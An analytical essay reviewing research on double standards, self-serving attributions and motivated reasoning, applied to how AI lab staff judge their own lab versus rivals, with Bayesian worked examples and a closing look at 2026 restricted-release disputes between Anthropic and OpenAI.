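When a Democrat approves of something that Democrats did, she might be favouring her own people or the party's aims. Reimer, Branković and colleagues (2025), in *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*, came closer to separating the two. In three preregistered experiments, they asked a total of 2,776 people which forms of protest were acceptable. They varied the protesters' class or race in the first and second experiments, and their cause in the second and third.

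Reimer and colleagues first needed a list of actions that people disagree about. They combined forms of protest suggested by 60 people with others from published work to make a list of 72. Another 143 people then rated how often each was acceptable. Everyone accepted petitions at least sometimes, and almost nobody accepted threats to attack the public. The researchers could learn little about anyone's standards from such items, so they kept 25 actions that were mostly in between, such as occupying a building, which 42% accepted at least sometimes, and blocking traffic, which 23% did.

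In each experiment, participants answered yes or no to whether each of the 25 actions was acceptable. Reimer and colleagues analysed the answers with item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate how hard a question is from how able a student is. Here it separates how acceptable an action is from how permissive the judge is:

Pr(yᵢⱼ = 1) = logit⁻¹(αᵢ(θⱼ + βᵢ))

The left side is the probability that person j accepts action i. On the right, θⱼ (theta) is how permissive the person is, βᵢ (beta) is how acceptable the action is, and αᵢ (alpha) is how sharply the action divides permissive people from strict ones. The function logit⁻¹(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

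If an action has β = 0 and α = 1, a person of average permissiveness (θ = 0) has a 50% probability of accepting it. Someone more permissive than 90% of people (θ = 1.28) has a 78% probability. If α is 3.6 instead of 1, the average person's probability remains 50% but the permissive person's rises to 99%, so an answer about this second action is much more informative about the respondent's permissiveness.

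Because the 25 actions stay almost the same throughout an experiment, a higher average θ among people who read about one set of protesters means that they judged the actions more leniently than people who read about another set. The researchers measured θ in standard deviations, so a difference of 0.5 means that one group of readers was half a standard deviation more permissive.

In the first experiment, Reimer and colleagues told 443 British people, in either working-class or professional jobs, about a fictional bill that would make it easier to fire one of those two kinds of worker. Participants reported more outrage when the bill threatened people like them, but they were no more permissive towards protesters of their own class (estimated difference 0.00, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.20). Both classes were slightly more permissive towards working-class protesters.

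For the second experiment, in January 2021, the researchers recruited 800 Black and 800 white Americans. The protesters they judged were mostly Black or mostly white, and were protesting for or against reducing police funding. Again, people did not favour protesters of their own race (0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.06), even if they identified strongly with their race.

The cause mattered, but only to some participants. Liberals, and people who rejected the idea that society is basically fair, accepted more forms of protest when the protesters wanted to cut police funding. Conservatives considered protests on both sides about equally unacceptable. Simply agreeing with the protesters' aim did not reliably predict how permissive participants were.

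The result may have been lopsided because the sample leaned liberal and the cause was progressive. For the third experiment, in June 2022, Reimer and colleagues therefore recruited equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and asked about protests for and against restricting abortion. Both groups in the final sample of 733 showed a double standard. Liberals were 0.90 standard deviations more permissive towards protesters who opposed restrictions, and conservatives were 0.24 more permissive towards those who supported them. Women were more permissive of protests against restrictions than expected from the other comparisons, but only by 0.14, and conservative women leaned the other way.

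These results seriously challenge the idea that people automatically excuse their own group. The second experiment was large enough to detect quite small differences, and it dealt with race and policing when both were prominent in American politics. The evidence about causes is narrower because it comes from three disputes in two polarised countries.

Reimer and colleagues also call it a double standard when people judge the same protest tactic differently depending on what the protesters want. This definition is broader than judging an act by who did it, because it would include someone who openly believes that a good cause justifies blocking a road and a bad one doesn't.

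### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Group membership is a poor predictor of double standards. French-Canadian students applied a double standard to two foreign powers, while British workers applied none to their own class. Conflict seems to matter more. *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law of research by Hannes Rusch and Isabel Thielmann, reports that bias against an out-group depends on how strongly a person perceives a conflict with it. The same person might be hostile to one out-group and friendly to another. This fits the contrast between the dot-counters, whose groups had no conflict, and the Democrats and Republicans.

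People also judge organisations by different standards depending on how much they like them. In *Political double standards in reliance on moral foundations* (2019), Eriksson, Simpson and Strimling asked Americans how much various considerations, such as whether corporations had suffered or been denied their rights, mattered in deciding whether something was wrong. Conservatives, who tend to like corporations more than liberals do, gave such considerations more weight when corporations were the victims and less when they were the perpetrators. Liberals did the same for news media.

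Probably few of these participants had a personal stake in the organisations, but they still changed which principles they considered relevant. In Britain, where opinions of corporations and the press are less tied to politics, Eriksson and colleagues found much weaker double standards. An employee who likes her lab might similarly care more about fairness when a government treats the lab badly than when the lab treats a supplier badly.

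Cohen argued that a group's position changes people's opinions most when the facts are ambiguous and the group is relevant to the issue. A lab is relevant to any judgment about AI releases, but the ambiguity varies. It is easier to check whether a company published a system card on launch day than whether its tests were "thorough". Double standards should therefore be larger for general verdicts such as "responsible" than for narrow questions about what a lab did.

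Intelligence and effort may not do much to reduce double standards. McKay's participants were no more independent of their party when they had to think harder. In a follow-up to the original task-assignment experiment, Valdesolo and DeSteno found that people who judged under mental load were as harsh on their own selfish choice as on someone else's. They concluded that leniency towards oneself comes from rationalising, which takes mental effort. The experiment tested how people excuse themselves, not their group, but it suggests that clever employees with time to reflect could produce better excuses for their own lab.

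### A lab as a group or as a cause

Psychologists call class, race and gender ascribed groups because people mostly don't choose them. Employees choose a lab and can leave it, and some join mainly for its stated goals. In these respects a lab is more like a political party or a protest movement than a social class, so Reimer's null results for ascribed groups are weak evidence that lab staff are even-handed.

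A shared moral purpose might also make a group more hostile to outsiders. *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* reviews earlier experiments in which real groups based on morality were more hostile than other groups. But its own experiment used groups newly formed around moral beliefs, and there a difference in beliefs was not enough to turn favouritism into hostility. Real moral groups usually also have a history of conflict, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

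The comparison with a cause is limited because the protesters in Reimer's experiments wanted opposite things, whereas rival labs' aims overlap. For example, Altman publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down. An employee who cares more about AI safety than about her employer should be pleased when a rival makes AI safer. Cohen's experiment gives reason to doubt that she would be, because their party's position mattered much more to the students than the welfare plan's contents. She could come to think of responsible development as whatever her own lab does, which would make her loyalty to the cause hard to distinguish from her loyalty to the company.

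The two kinds of loyalty should still produce different patterns. If staff treat their lab as a cause, they should be most lenient about acts they think serve its purpose. An Anthropic researcher might accept training a more powerful Claude because she thinks a safety-minded company needs to be at the frontier. An OpenAI researcher might accept a quick release because it gives more people access to AI. Each might object to the same act by the other company because she has less faith in its purpose. Neither would have a special reason to excuse her employer for underpaying contractors, whereas staff who treat their lab as a team should be inclined to excuse that too.

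The cause explanation also implies that employees who believe most in a lab's mission could have the largest double standard, while those who joined for the salary might have hardly any. But a firm objection to the act itself could outweigh belief in the mission. Conservatives in the police experiment disapproved of disruptive protest whichever side was protesting. Similarly, an employee who thinks no company should yet train a more powerful model would have the same reason to condemn her own lab and its rivals.

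## Studies of companies that judge themselves and their competitors

Most participants in the experiments on double standards were students or members of the public, who risked little by giving a slanted answer, whereas a chief executive explaining a bad year has his pay and job to defend. Researchers have studied how executives explain their companies' results, how managers compare their own ethics with other people's, and when employees will do wrong for an employer. None of these studies asked employees to judge the same act attributed either to their own company or to a competitor, so they are less direct evidence than the experiments with welfare plans and drone strikes.

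### Letters to shareholders

A company's annual report usually includes a letter in which the chief executive or chairman tells shareholders how the year went and why. Since the early 1980s, researchers have used these letters to test whether companies credit themselves for successes and blame circumstances for failures, as individuals often do.

Tessarolo, Pagliarussi and da Luz (2010), in *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives*, read the letters of 49 Brazilian companies for 2002, a bad year for the economy, and 2003, a good one. Among 1,957 phrases they found 234 explanations of the company's performance. They recorded whether each one explained good news, such as higher sales, or bad news, such as a plant closure, and whether the cause it gave was internal, such as management's strategy, or external, such as inflation or government policy. Two accounting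 students and one of the researchers coded the letters separately, and disagreed mostly about which sentences counted as explanations.

| | Internal cause | External cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 162 (90%) | 18 (10%) | 180 |
| Bad news | 9 (16.7%) | 45 (83.3%) | 54 |

The companies cited internal causes in 9 of their 54 explanations of bad news. If they had explained good and bad news in the same way, the number would have been about 39. The Brazilian stock index nearly doubled in 2003, yet the companies that performed poorly that year blamed outside conditions for all nine pieces of bad news they explained.

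Tessarolo and her colleagues built on older American work. Bettman and Weitz (1983) examined 181 letters from 1972, a good year, and 1974, a bad one. Companies tended to attribute bad results to temporary outside causes they couldn't control, and good results to lasting internal causes they could. The bias was stronger in the bad year. Staw, McKechnie and Puffer (1983) compared the 1977 letters of 49 very successful companies and 32 very unsuccessful ones. They also found self-serving explanations, with no significant difference between the two groups.

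In *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, Tsang (2002) repeated Bettman and Weitz's study with 208 annual reports from Singapore and found the same general pattern. But the evidence for taking credit is more consistent than the evidence for avoiding blame. Hooghiemstra (2003) reviewed the research and concluded that chief executives in Western countries strongly tend to take credit, whereas their readiness to deflect blame depends on their culture and on how stable the company's performance is.

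A one-sided explanation can still be true, since recessions do hurt sales. The letters also cover only a company's own results. To find a double standard, researchers would need to know how the same managers explained a similar loss at a competitor.

Companies may also avoid some excuses that AI labs can use. Hooghiemstra thinks a company is unlikely to blame a disappointing year on a competitor's strengths, because investors might move their money to the competitor. A lab that blames a hurried release on a rival's upcoming launch risks less, because it doesn't have to admit that the rival's model is better.

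### Presentation or belief

Shareholder letters serve as public relations as well as explanation. Psychologists call attempts to control how other people see us "impression management". But managers might also believe what they write. People who expect their efforts to succeed tend to look for an outside cause when they fail, and they can sincerely believe a flattering explanation even if it appeals to them because it protects their self-esteem.

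Bettman and Weitz tried to separate reasoning from self-protection by comparing good and bad years. A manager who simply reasons from the available information should find fewer outside causes for a bad result when the economy is booming. Managers' explanations of bad results fitted this prediction, but their explanations of good results looked more like self-protection. Tsang's data from Singapore more clearly supported the view that managers reason from information.

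The best evidence that companies deliberately manage how they look comes from companies that accepted blame. Salancik and Meindl (1984) studied 18 American companies' letters over 18 years. Managers of companies with unstable results claimed responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more often than managers of stable companies, and seemed reluctant to blame outside conditions. Salancik and Meindl argue that these managers had little real control and wanted to look as if they had more. By the same logic, a lab that takes full responsibility for a security failure may be trying to reassure officials that it is in control. Its apology would then be weak evidence that its staff judge their own lab and rivals by the same standard.

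Aerts (2005) compared 95 Belgian companies listed on a stock exchange with 72 unlisted ones. The listed companies, which face more outside scrutiny, gave more explanations and were more likely to blame external causes for bad results. This also suggests that companies choose such explanations to look better to outsiders. If the same is true of AI labs, a stock market listing could make Anthropic's and OpenAI's public explanations more defensive without changing what their staff believe.

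Clapham and Schwenk (1991) found evidence that the bias may not come from impression management. They expected regulators to see through impression management, making it less useful to regulated companies. But the letters of 20 American gas and electricity companies still showed the usual pattern. Clapham and Schwenk suggested that executives remember the events leading up to good and bad results differently. Because they studied only utilities, they couldn't measure directly whether regulation had weakened the bias.

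Executives also explain results this way when they have less time to prepare. Chen (2012), in *Internal and External Attributions by Managers in Earnings Conference Calls*, analysed 50,434 calls in which managers discussed results with financial analysts and investors. He used chief executives' pronouns as a rough measure, counting "I" and "we" as signs of an internal explanation and words such as "they" as signs of an external one. In 80 calls he had coded by hand, this measure identified the type of explanation correctly 74% of the time. Chief executives tended to credit internal factors for good earnings and blame external factors for bad ones. Part of each call is scripted, but analysts' questions mostly are not, so careful drafting is unlikely to fully account for this pattern.

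Chen also found that investors reacted negatively when managers cited internal causes. If taking credit tends to backfire, managers are less likely to be doing it purely out of calculation. However, the bias was weaker among chief executives who had been with the company for less time and at companies whose revenue was growing faster. Chen thinks these executives worry more about how investors and future employers will react, which would mean they can restrain the bias when they have reason to.

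Presentation and belief probably both contribute to these explanations.

### Managers who expect less of other people

In 1961 Raymond Baumhart, a Jesuit priest and doctoral student at Harvard Business School, surveyed 1,700 businessmen about ethics. They thought the "average" businessman would tolerate padded expense accounts and stock trading on inside information, according to Time's *Confessional* (1961). An overwhelming majority gave what Time called "proper answers" for themselves, but they strongly doubted that others would follow the same standards. Brenner and Molander updated the survey in 1977, again with readers of the *Harvard Business Review*.

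If the businessmen in Baumhart's survey were typical, their answers can't all have been accurate, because a typical group can't be much more ethical than the average businessman. Some may have flattered themselves, and others may have been too cynical about everyone else. Admitting to bad intentions is also harder than suspecting them in a stranger, so the businessmen may have answered more honestly about other people than about themselves.

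But this doesn't show a double standard, because the executives may have condemned padded expenses no matter who claimed them and only expected others to claim them more often. An AI lab employee might similarly apply one rule about safety testing to every lab and expect only rivals to break it.

The survey also provides little evidence about loyalty to a company, because it compared the executives with businessmen in general. An executive who thought himself unusually honest might have had no higher opinion of his own colleagues than of a competitor's.

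### Doing wrong for an employer

Research on unethical behaviour at work addresses loyalty more directly. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, studied unethical acts that employees commit to benefit their employer. Examples in the BYU Marriott School of Management's *Why Employees Do Bad Things for Companies They Love* include lying to placate customers, selling unsafe products and shredding documents.

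Umphress and colleagues surveyed employees in two field studies. They expected those who identified strongly with their employer, seeing it as part of who they are, to be more willing to behave unethically on its behalf. But identification was linked to such behaviour only among employees who also believed strongly in reciprocity, meaning that they should repay good treatment from the company.

BYU Marriott School of Management gives the example of a community activist who works for a manufacturer with social programmes. Believing in the company's mission would not by itself make her more likely to cut corners, but believing in it and also feeling that she owed the company something would. The studies were surveys, so they can't show that either belief causes misconduct.

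Research since then has found a weak overall link between identification and these acts. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples with 8,861 participants and estimated an average correlation of 0.188. A correlation of that size would mean that differences in identification account for less than 4% of the variation in such behaviour. The link did not vary significantly with how long people had worked for the company. *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons*, a study of professional workers, casts doubt on whether identification predicts this behaviour at all, which is a reason for caution in applying the link to AI researchers, who are also professionals.

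*When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* (Umphress and Bingham, 2011) proposed that loyal employees may do wrong because they stop noticing that the act raises a moral question. Researchers in China and the United States have since found support for a similar idea. Employees who identified more with their company were more inclined to set aside their usual moral standards, and this was associated with more unethical behaviour on the company's behalf. The connection was stronger among employees who thought their industry was more competitive. An experiment with fictional scenarios gave the same results, which makes it more likely that identification and competition were causes. Staff at AI labs often describe their industry as a race, so they could be especially prone to this.

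Self-interest seems to matter more than loyalty when employees act unethically for their company. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) found that, across earlier studies, such acts had an average correlation of 0.09 with traits and attitudes connected with helping the employer and 0.33 with those connected with helping oneself. Some employees who seem to be protecting their company may therefore be protecting a bonus or a promotion.

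Employees can be willing to do wrong for their employer without holding a double standard. A salesman who would mislead a customer for his own company, for example, might think it normal for a competitor's salesman to do the same. The studies would be better evidence about double standards if they had also asked employees what they thought of competitors who did the same things.

### Shares, missions and moves between labs

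Lab employees often own shares in their employer, which gives them a financial reason to want outsiders to think well of it. The findings on self-interest suggest that this incentive could affect their conduct more than affection for the company does. It should be strongest at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the shares' value depends almost entirely on AI. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, so the value of their shares depends less on whether people consider one model release responsible.

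A safety mission is harder to compare with anything in these studies. Umphress and colleagues' results suggest that believing in a mission isn't enough to make people willing to do things they would normally consider wrong. But employees who treat their lab as a cause may see nothing wrong with an act that serves it. The mission could also make them stricter, if they joined because of the company's promises and then saw it break one.

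People who have worked at two rival labs have inside knowledge of both, and some may still own shares in their former employer and so have a stake in both. But they are not a random sample of employees. People who leave a company after disagreements, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, may judge it more harshly than those who stayed. Someone who moved mainly for better pay has less need to justify leaving. A study that treated all of them as neutral would miss this difference.

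## When different verdicts on the same act are justified

An employee can own shares in her lab, believe in its mission and still be right that it is more careful than a rival. If she is right, she should judge some acts differently depending on which lab does them, because few differences between labs are more relevant than how careful they are.

### The case for judging labs differently

The risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, as Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on how its developer designs and tests safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

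Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and one lab's tests catch 95% of such flaws while another's catch 80%. The chance of releasing a dangerously flawed model is 0.5% for the first lab and 2% for the second. Anyone who knew those figures would be right to object more to the second lab's release, even if the two models were equally capable and came out on the same day.

Staff may also have good evidence that they can't share. An engineer who saw her managers postpone a profitable launch because of one worrying test result has good reason to trust them next time, even though she can't prove it to an outsider.

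The defence that one's own lab is more careful applies only to dangers that care reduces. A launch can push competitors to hurry even if the lab tested its model well. An engineer may fairly think her own lab's launch is less likely to harm the public directly, but she needs another reason to think it is less likely to speed up the race between labs.

It also supports only a comparison between the two labs. Mowshowitz writes of Anthropic that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. If the highest acceptable chance of releasing a dangerous model were 0.1%, both labs in the example should have waited, and the more careful lab's staff would be wrong to call their launch responsible.

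### A worked example

Trust in a lab also affects what people should conclude about its motives. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that her own lab acts from sincere caution and a 40% chance that a rival does. Each lab then restricts a new model to a small group of customers. She thinks a sincere lab is twice as likely to do this as an insincere one.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The judge multiplies her starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the act is if the lab is sincere than if it isn't:

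new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For her own lab, the odds double from 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33 to 4.67, a probability of 82%. For the rival, they double from 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67 to 1.33, or 57%. She still trusts her own lab more, but she has used the same rule for both and thinks better of both. The gap between them has narrowed from 30 percentage points to 25.

A second judge starts with the same figures and interprets her own lab's restriction the same way. But she regards the rival's restriction as a publicity stunt, half as likely to come from a sincere lab as from an insincere one. The rival's odds of being sincere fall from 0.67 to 0.33, a probability of 25%, and the gap between the two labs grows to 57 percentage points.

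If the labs keep restricting models, and each restriction counts as separate evidence, the two judges end up far apart:

| Restrictions so far | Own lab (both judges) | Rival (first judge) | Rival (second judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| One | 82% | 57% | 25% |
| Two | 90% | 73% | 14% |
| Three | 95% | 84% | 8% |

Distrust of the rival doesn't justify the second judge's different reading of its act, because she already allowed for that distrust by starting at 40%. It does explain why the rival should end up with a lower figure than her own lab. To count the same act in favour of one lab and against the other, she needs a reason to think that insincere labs in the rival's position restrict models more often than sincere ones do.

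### When the same act can count for one lab and against another

She might have such a reason. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she reasonably concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he just as reasonably concludes that Jones is better.

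Jern and colleagues proved that if two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, it must move them in the same direction, however different their starting beliefs. Two people can rationally move in opposite directions only if some third factor affects what the evidence means and they disagree about that factor. In the chess game, the third factor is who has the white pieces.

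A shortage of computing capacity could change what restricting a model suggests about a lab's sincerity. Suppose that when capacity is plentiful, a sincere lab cites safety to restrict a powerful model 60% of the time and an insincere lab does so 30% of the time. That gives the first judge's ratio of two. When capacity is short, suppose an insincere lab does so 90% of the time, because caution sounds better than a shortage, and a sincere lab only 45% of the time, because it sometimes admits to the shortage. Among labs short of capacity, the ratio is then one half, as the second judge assumed, and a restriction is evidence of insincerity.

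When she isn't sure whether the rival is short of capacity, these figures imply that she should count the restriction against it only if she thinks a shortage is more than 40% likely. She can check for a shortage, for example by finding out whether the rival is rationing its other products. She also has to ask whether her own lab is short of capacity.

Jern and colleagues used their analysis to reinterpret well-known experiments. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed, which many psychologists considered plainly irrational.

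But suppose Alice thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty works and only 20% likely that most experts believe it does. She also thinks that studies usually find the truth when the experts are right, but could go either way when the experts are wrong. She then takes conflicting studies as a sign that the experts are wrong, which for her mostly means that the death penalty works. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, her belief that it works rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob starts with the opposite beliefs, and his belief that it works falls from 20% to about 12%.

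Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule out that participants reasoned this way. They also ran simulations with random probabilities, using only structures that allow two people's beliefs to move apart. Beliefs did so in roughly 5% to 12% of trials. Rational divergence is therefore possible without very special assumptions, but people can't take it for granted. In a new experiment that Jern and colleagues ran, participants tended to change their beliefs in the directions the analysis predicted.

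Another of their examples is closer to a security incident at an AI lab. In 1991 Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it wasn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters might expect breakdowns even at a safe plant, as long as operators contain them, while opponents might see any breakdown as a sign of danger.

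Two AI researchers could disagree about whether a contained breach is reassuring or alarming because they have different outlooks. That can't justify one researcher finding a contained breach reassuring at her own lab and alarming at a rival, because she has only one view of what contained breaches mean. To treat the two cases differently, she needs to point to a difference between the labs or between the breaches.

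### What the experiments on bias can't separate

Much of the evidence for double standards has the same problem. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticise the two usual ways of testing whether political motives distort people's reasoning. Experimenters either attribute the same information to different parties or describe the same research method as producing different results. They then assume that any difference in people's reactions comes from wanting a particular answer.

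That assumption holds only if the change affects people's reasoning solely through their motives. Tappin and colleagues argue that it often affects other things too. When Cohen told students that Republicans supported a welfare plan, for example, he may have made Democrats want to dislike it, but he also gave them a clue about what the plan might do. A student who used that clue could have reacted differently to the two labels without any wish to favour her party.

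This criticism applies to all 51 experiments whose effects Ditto and colleagues averaged. It makes them weaker evidence of why people judged matched information differently, or of how much of the difference was unwarranted. An experiment that changed only the name of the lab behind a release would have the same weakness, because employees might assume that the two labs had run different tests.

Some researchers have found ways around the problem. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) had people answer factual questions with an estimate they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might not be truthful then told them it was one or the other. Someone reasoning by Bayes' rule would learn nothing about the source from this, because they considered both messages equally likely to be true. But people still trusted the source more when its message suited their politics,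 on subjects including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws.

In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) used more realistic information and got a different result. They told Americans about real ballot proposals, including who supported them and some reasons for or against. The order of the information shouldn't matter to someone reasoning by Bayes' rule. But if learning a party's position makes people want to agree with it, the position should have more effect when they learn it first, because it can then bias how they read the reasons.

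Little and Nunnari found no sign of this. An endorsement from a participant's own party influenced voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour of the proposal did, but its influence was no greater when it came first. The participants may simply have considered their party a good guide.

In a second experiment, people had to argue for or against a proposal. Some learned their side before reading about the proposal, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people assigned to argue for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who learned their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%.

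The two papers suggest that motivated reasoning is real but doesn't explain every difference in verdicts that looks like it. Little and Nunnari's results also give some reason to expect more of it from people who have to argue their lab's case, such as executives, lobbyists and staff who defend the company online. An engineer who only follows the news about a rival may be less prone to it.

### Where the initial trust comes from

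The first judge in the worked example used her starting figures correctly, but she may have had no good reason for them. Little and Nunnari point out that people respond to new information in much the same way whether they trust something because they want to or because they have good evidence. When the judge goes from 70% to 82%, we therefore can't tell whether the 70% came from loyalty or experience.

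If an impartial person with the same evidence would start at 50% for each lab, both should rise to 67% after one restriction. The 25-point gap between the judge's 82% and 57% would then be a double standard, even though she calculated correctly. Someone who cites prior trust to defend a gap in favor of her own lab still has to explain how she came by that trust.

A lab employee can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose she distrusts a rival because its leaders once exaggerated a safety claim. Because of that distrust, she reads the rival's next restriction as a stunt, and then counts the stunt as further evidence against it. After a few years she may feel that she has a long record of the rival's bad conduct, when most of it consists of her own interpretations based on that first exaggeration.

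Suppose the staff at each of five labs believe that their own lab is the most careful. At most one group can be right, so if the labs are the same size, at least four fifths of these people are wrong. All five groups could also cite inside knowledge and their colleagues' good character. An employee who knows this should give less weight to how confident she and her colleagues feel, because people at the other labs feel equally confident.

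An employee who thinks her lab is more careful than its rivals may have better evidence than staff at those labs do, but it would have to cover more than her own lab. Having watched colleagues handle one launch well, she knows that her lab can be careful, but not that it is more careful than four companies whose launches she has never watched. Her colleagues' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who thought another lab was more careful may have gone to work there. Outside assessments, such as published safety grades, at least cover several labs.

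The five beliefs conflict only if they are about the same thing. One lab could have the best security and another the most thorough tests, and the staff of both could be right to be proud. But they would be wrong to define being careful as whatever their own lab does best.

### The claim that the safer lab must lead

Beliefs about which lab is safest matter most when staff use them to justify racing. They argue that powerful AI is coming anyway and that their lab would handle it more safely than others, so it should stay at the front. According to So8res, leaders of AI companies regularly offer some version of this argument as an excuse for building a technology they admit could destroy humanity.

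Amodei calls Anthropic's version a "Race to the Top", in which a lab shows that responsible practices are possible and makes competitors want to copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the strategy works better for the leading company, though it works to some extent for others, and he denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before someone builds unsafe AI. He acknowledges, however, that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

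Others have understood Anthropic's strategy differently. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front of the race to keep its research relevant, but not at the very front, where it would speed the race up. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that the company's conduct now reveals a much bolder plan to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use up its lead doing safety research.

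For any lab, the argument depends on three claims: that others are likely to build equally dangerous AI if this lab holds back, that the lab is safer than whoever would otherwise lead and will remain so under the pressure of leading, and that its lead will do some good, either by influencing competitors or by buying time. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would buy little time. But it accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps the company influence policy.

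Even if all of this is true, the benefit has to exceed the harm that racing does by giving everyone less time. In a simple model with two labs, racing reduces the overall risk only if

Δp × (r_rival − r_own) > a

Here Δp is how much racing raises the chance that the safer lab leads, r_rival and r_own are the chances of disaster if the rival lab or one's own lab leads, and a is the extra risk from speeding everyone up.

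Suppose racing raises a lab's chance of leading from 40% to 60%. Its staff put the risk of disaster at 8% if they lead and 12% if the rival does, and think racing adds 1 percentage point whoever leads. The benefit of racing is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points, less than the 1 point of harm, so they should not race. If they put the risk at 20% if the rival leads, the benefit is 2.4 points and they should race.

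The case for racing failed in the first calculation and succeeded in the second only because they thought worse of the rival, since nothing about their own lab had changed. With these figures, they only need to put the rival's risk above 13% to justify racing, so people who already want to race have a reason to find the rival reckless. Zarkesh came to think, in Anthropic's case, that a charitable view of competitors makes it harder for a lab to justify its own acceleration.

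Staff at every lab can use the same reasoning. OpenAI staff could use it if they thought Anthropic would keep powerful AI from most people, and Meta staff could use it about both. If each group races because it fears the others, together they may cause the hurried development they all fear. Each could then cite the others' speed as proof that it had been right to worry.

Thompson's (2026) *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raises a similar suspicion, arguing that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively. This is an outsider's interpretation, and a convenient belief can still be true. A rival may really be reckless, and staff who benefit from noticing this may notice it first. Their incentive is a reason to check their evidence about the rival, but not to assume they are wrong.

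People who make this argument show whether they are sincere partly by how they react when a rival becomes more careful. If they want a careful lab to lead because they want less risk, they should be pleased and less determined to stay ahead. The Race to the Top should have this effect by design, since it matters less who leads as more competitors copy the leader's safety practices. So8res adds that anyone who builds superintelligence because they think others would do it worse has a duty to try to change the circumstances that make this necessary. A lab could, for example, support binding rules that would slow it down along with its rivals.

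### Three questions

An employee who judges a rival more harshly than her own lab for the same act should be able to name a specific difference that matters to that act, such as a test that her lab ran and the rival skipped. She should be able to establish it without relying on her general opinion of the rival. "They don't care about safety" doesn't qualify, because it is the conclusion she needs to support. The difference also has to be big enough to justify the gap between her verdicts. A slightly shorter period of testing might justify rating the rival one point lower, but not five.

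A lab employee can test her verdict by asking whether she would accept the same reasoning if the labs changed places. If she excuses her own lab's early launch because a competitor was about to launch, she should accept that excuse from the competitor. If her reason is that her lab tests more thoroughly, she should rate the rival higher whenever the rival tests more thoroughly. And if she thinks a lab may race because its staff sincerely believe it is the safest, she can tell a rival's staff that they are mistaken about the facts, but she can't condemn them merely for racing on that belief.

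A judge should be able to say what the rival could have done to make her think better of it. If one act lowers her opinion, the opposite act should have raised it. Suppose the second judge starts out 40% confident that the rival is sincere. She thinks a sincere lab in its position would restrict its model 30% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time. A restriction should then lower her confidence to 25%, and a wide release should raise it to about 54%. Weighted by how likely she thought each act was, these two figures average to the original 40%.

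Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* explains that, in all standard Bayesian reasoning, someone who can predict which way new evidence will move her opinion should have moved it already. *Rational Polarization* argues that predictable shifts can sometimes be rational, but only by rejecting the standard assumptions, so breaking this rule doesn't prove bias. It still suggests bias if a staff member who calls a rival lab's restricted release a stunt would have called a wide release reckless, because she would have thought less of the rival whichever it chose.

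## Cases of release decisions

In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's restricted release of a new model "fear-based marketing". Nine days later he announced that OpenAI would soon offer a restricted model of its own. This is the strongest candidate for a double standard among the public disputes over releases, because the same person spoke about two similar decisions within days. In two older disputes, over xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3, the critics were less one-sided or the labs' actions were less alike.

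### Restricted cybersecurity models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws that let attackers break into software or crash it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. It wrote that it needed better safeguards against dangerous outputs before it could offer such a capable model to everyone.

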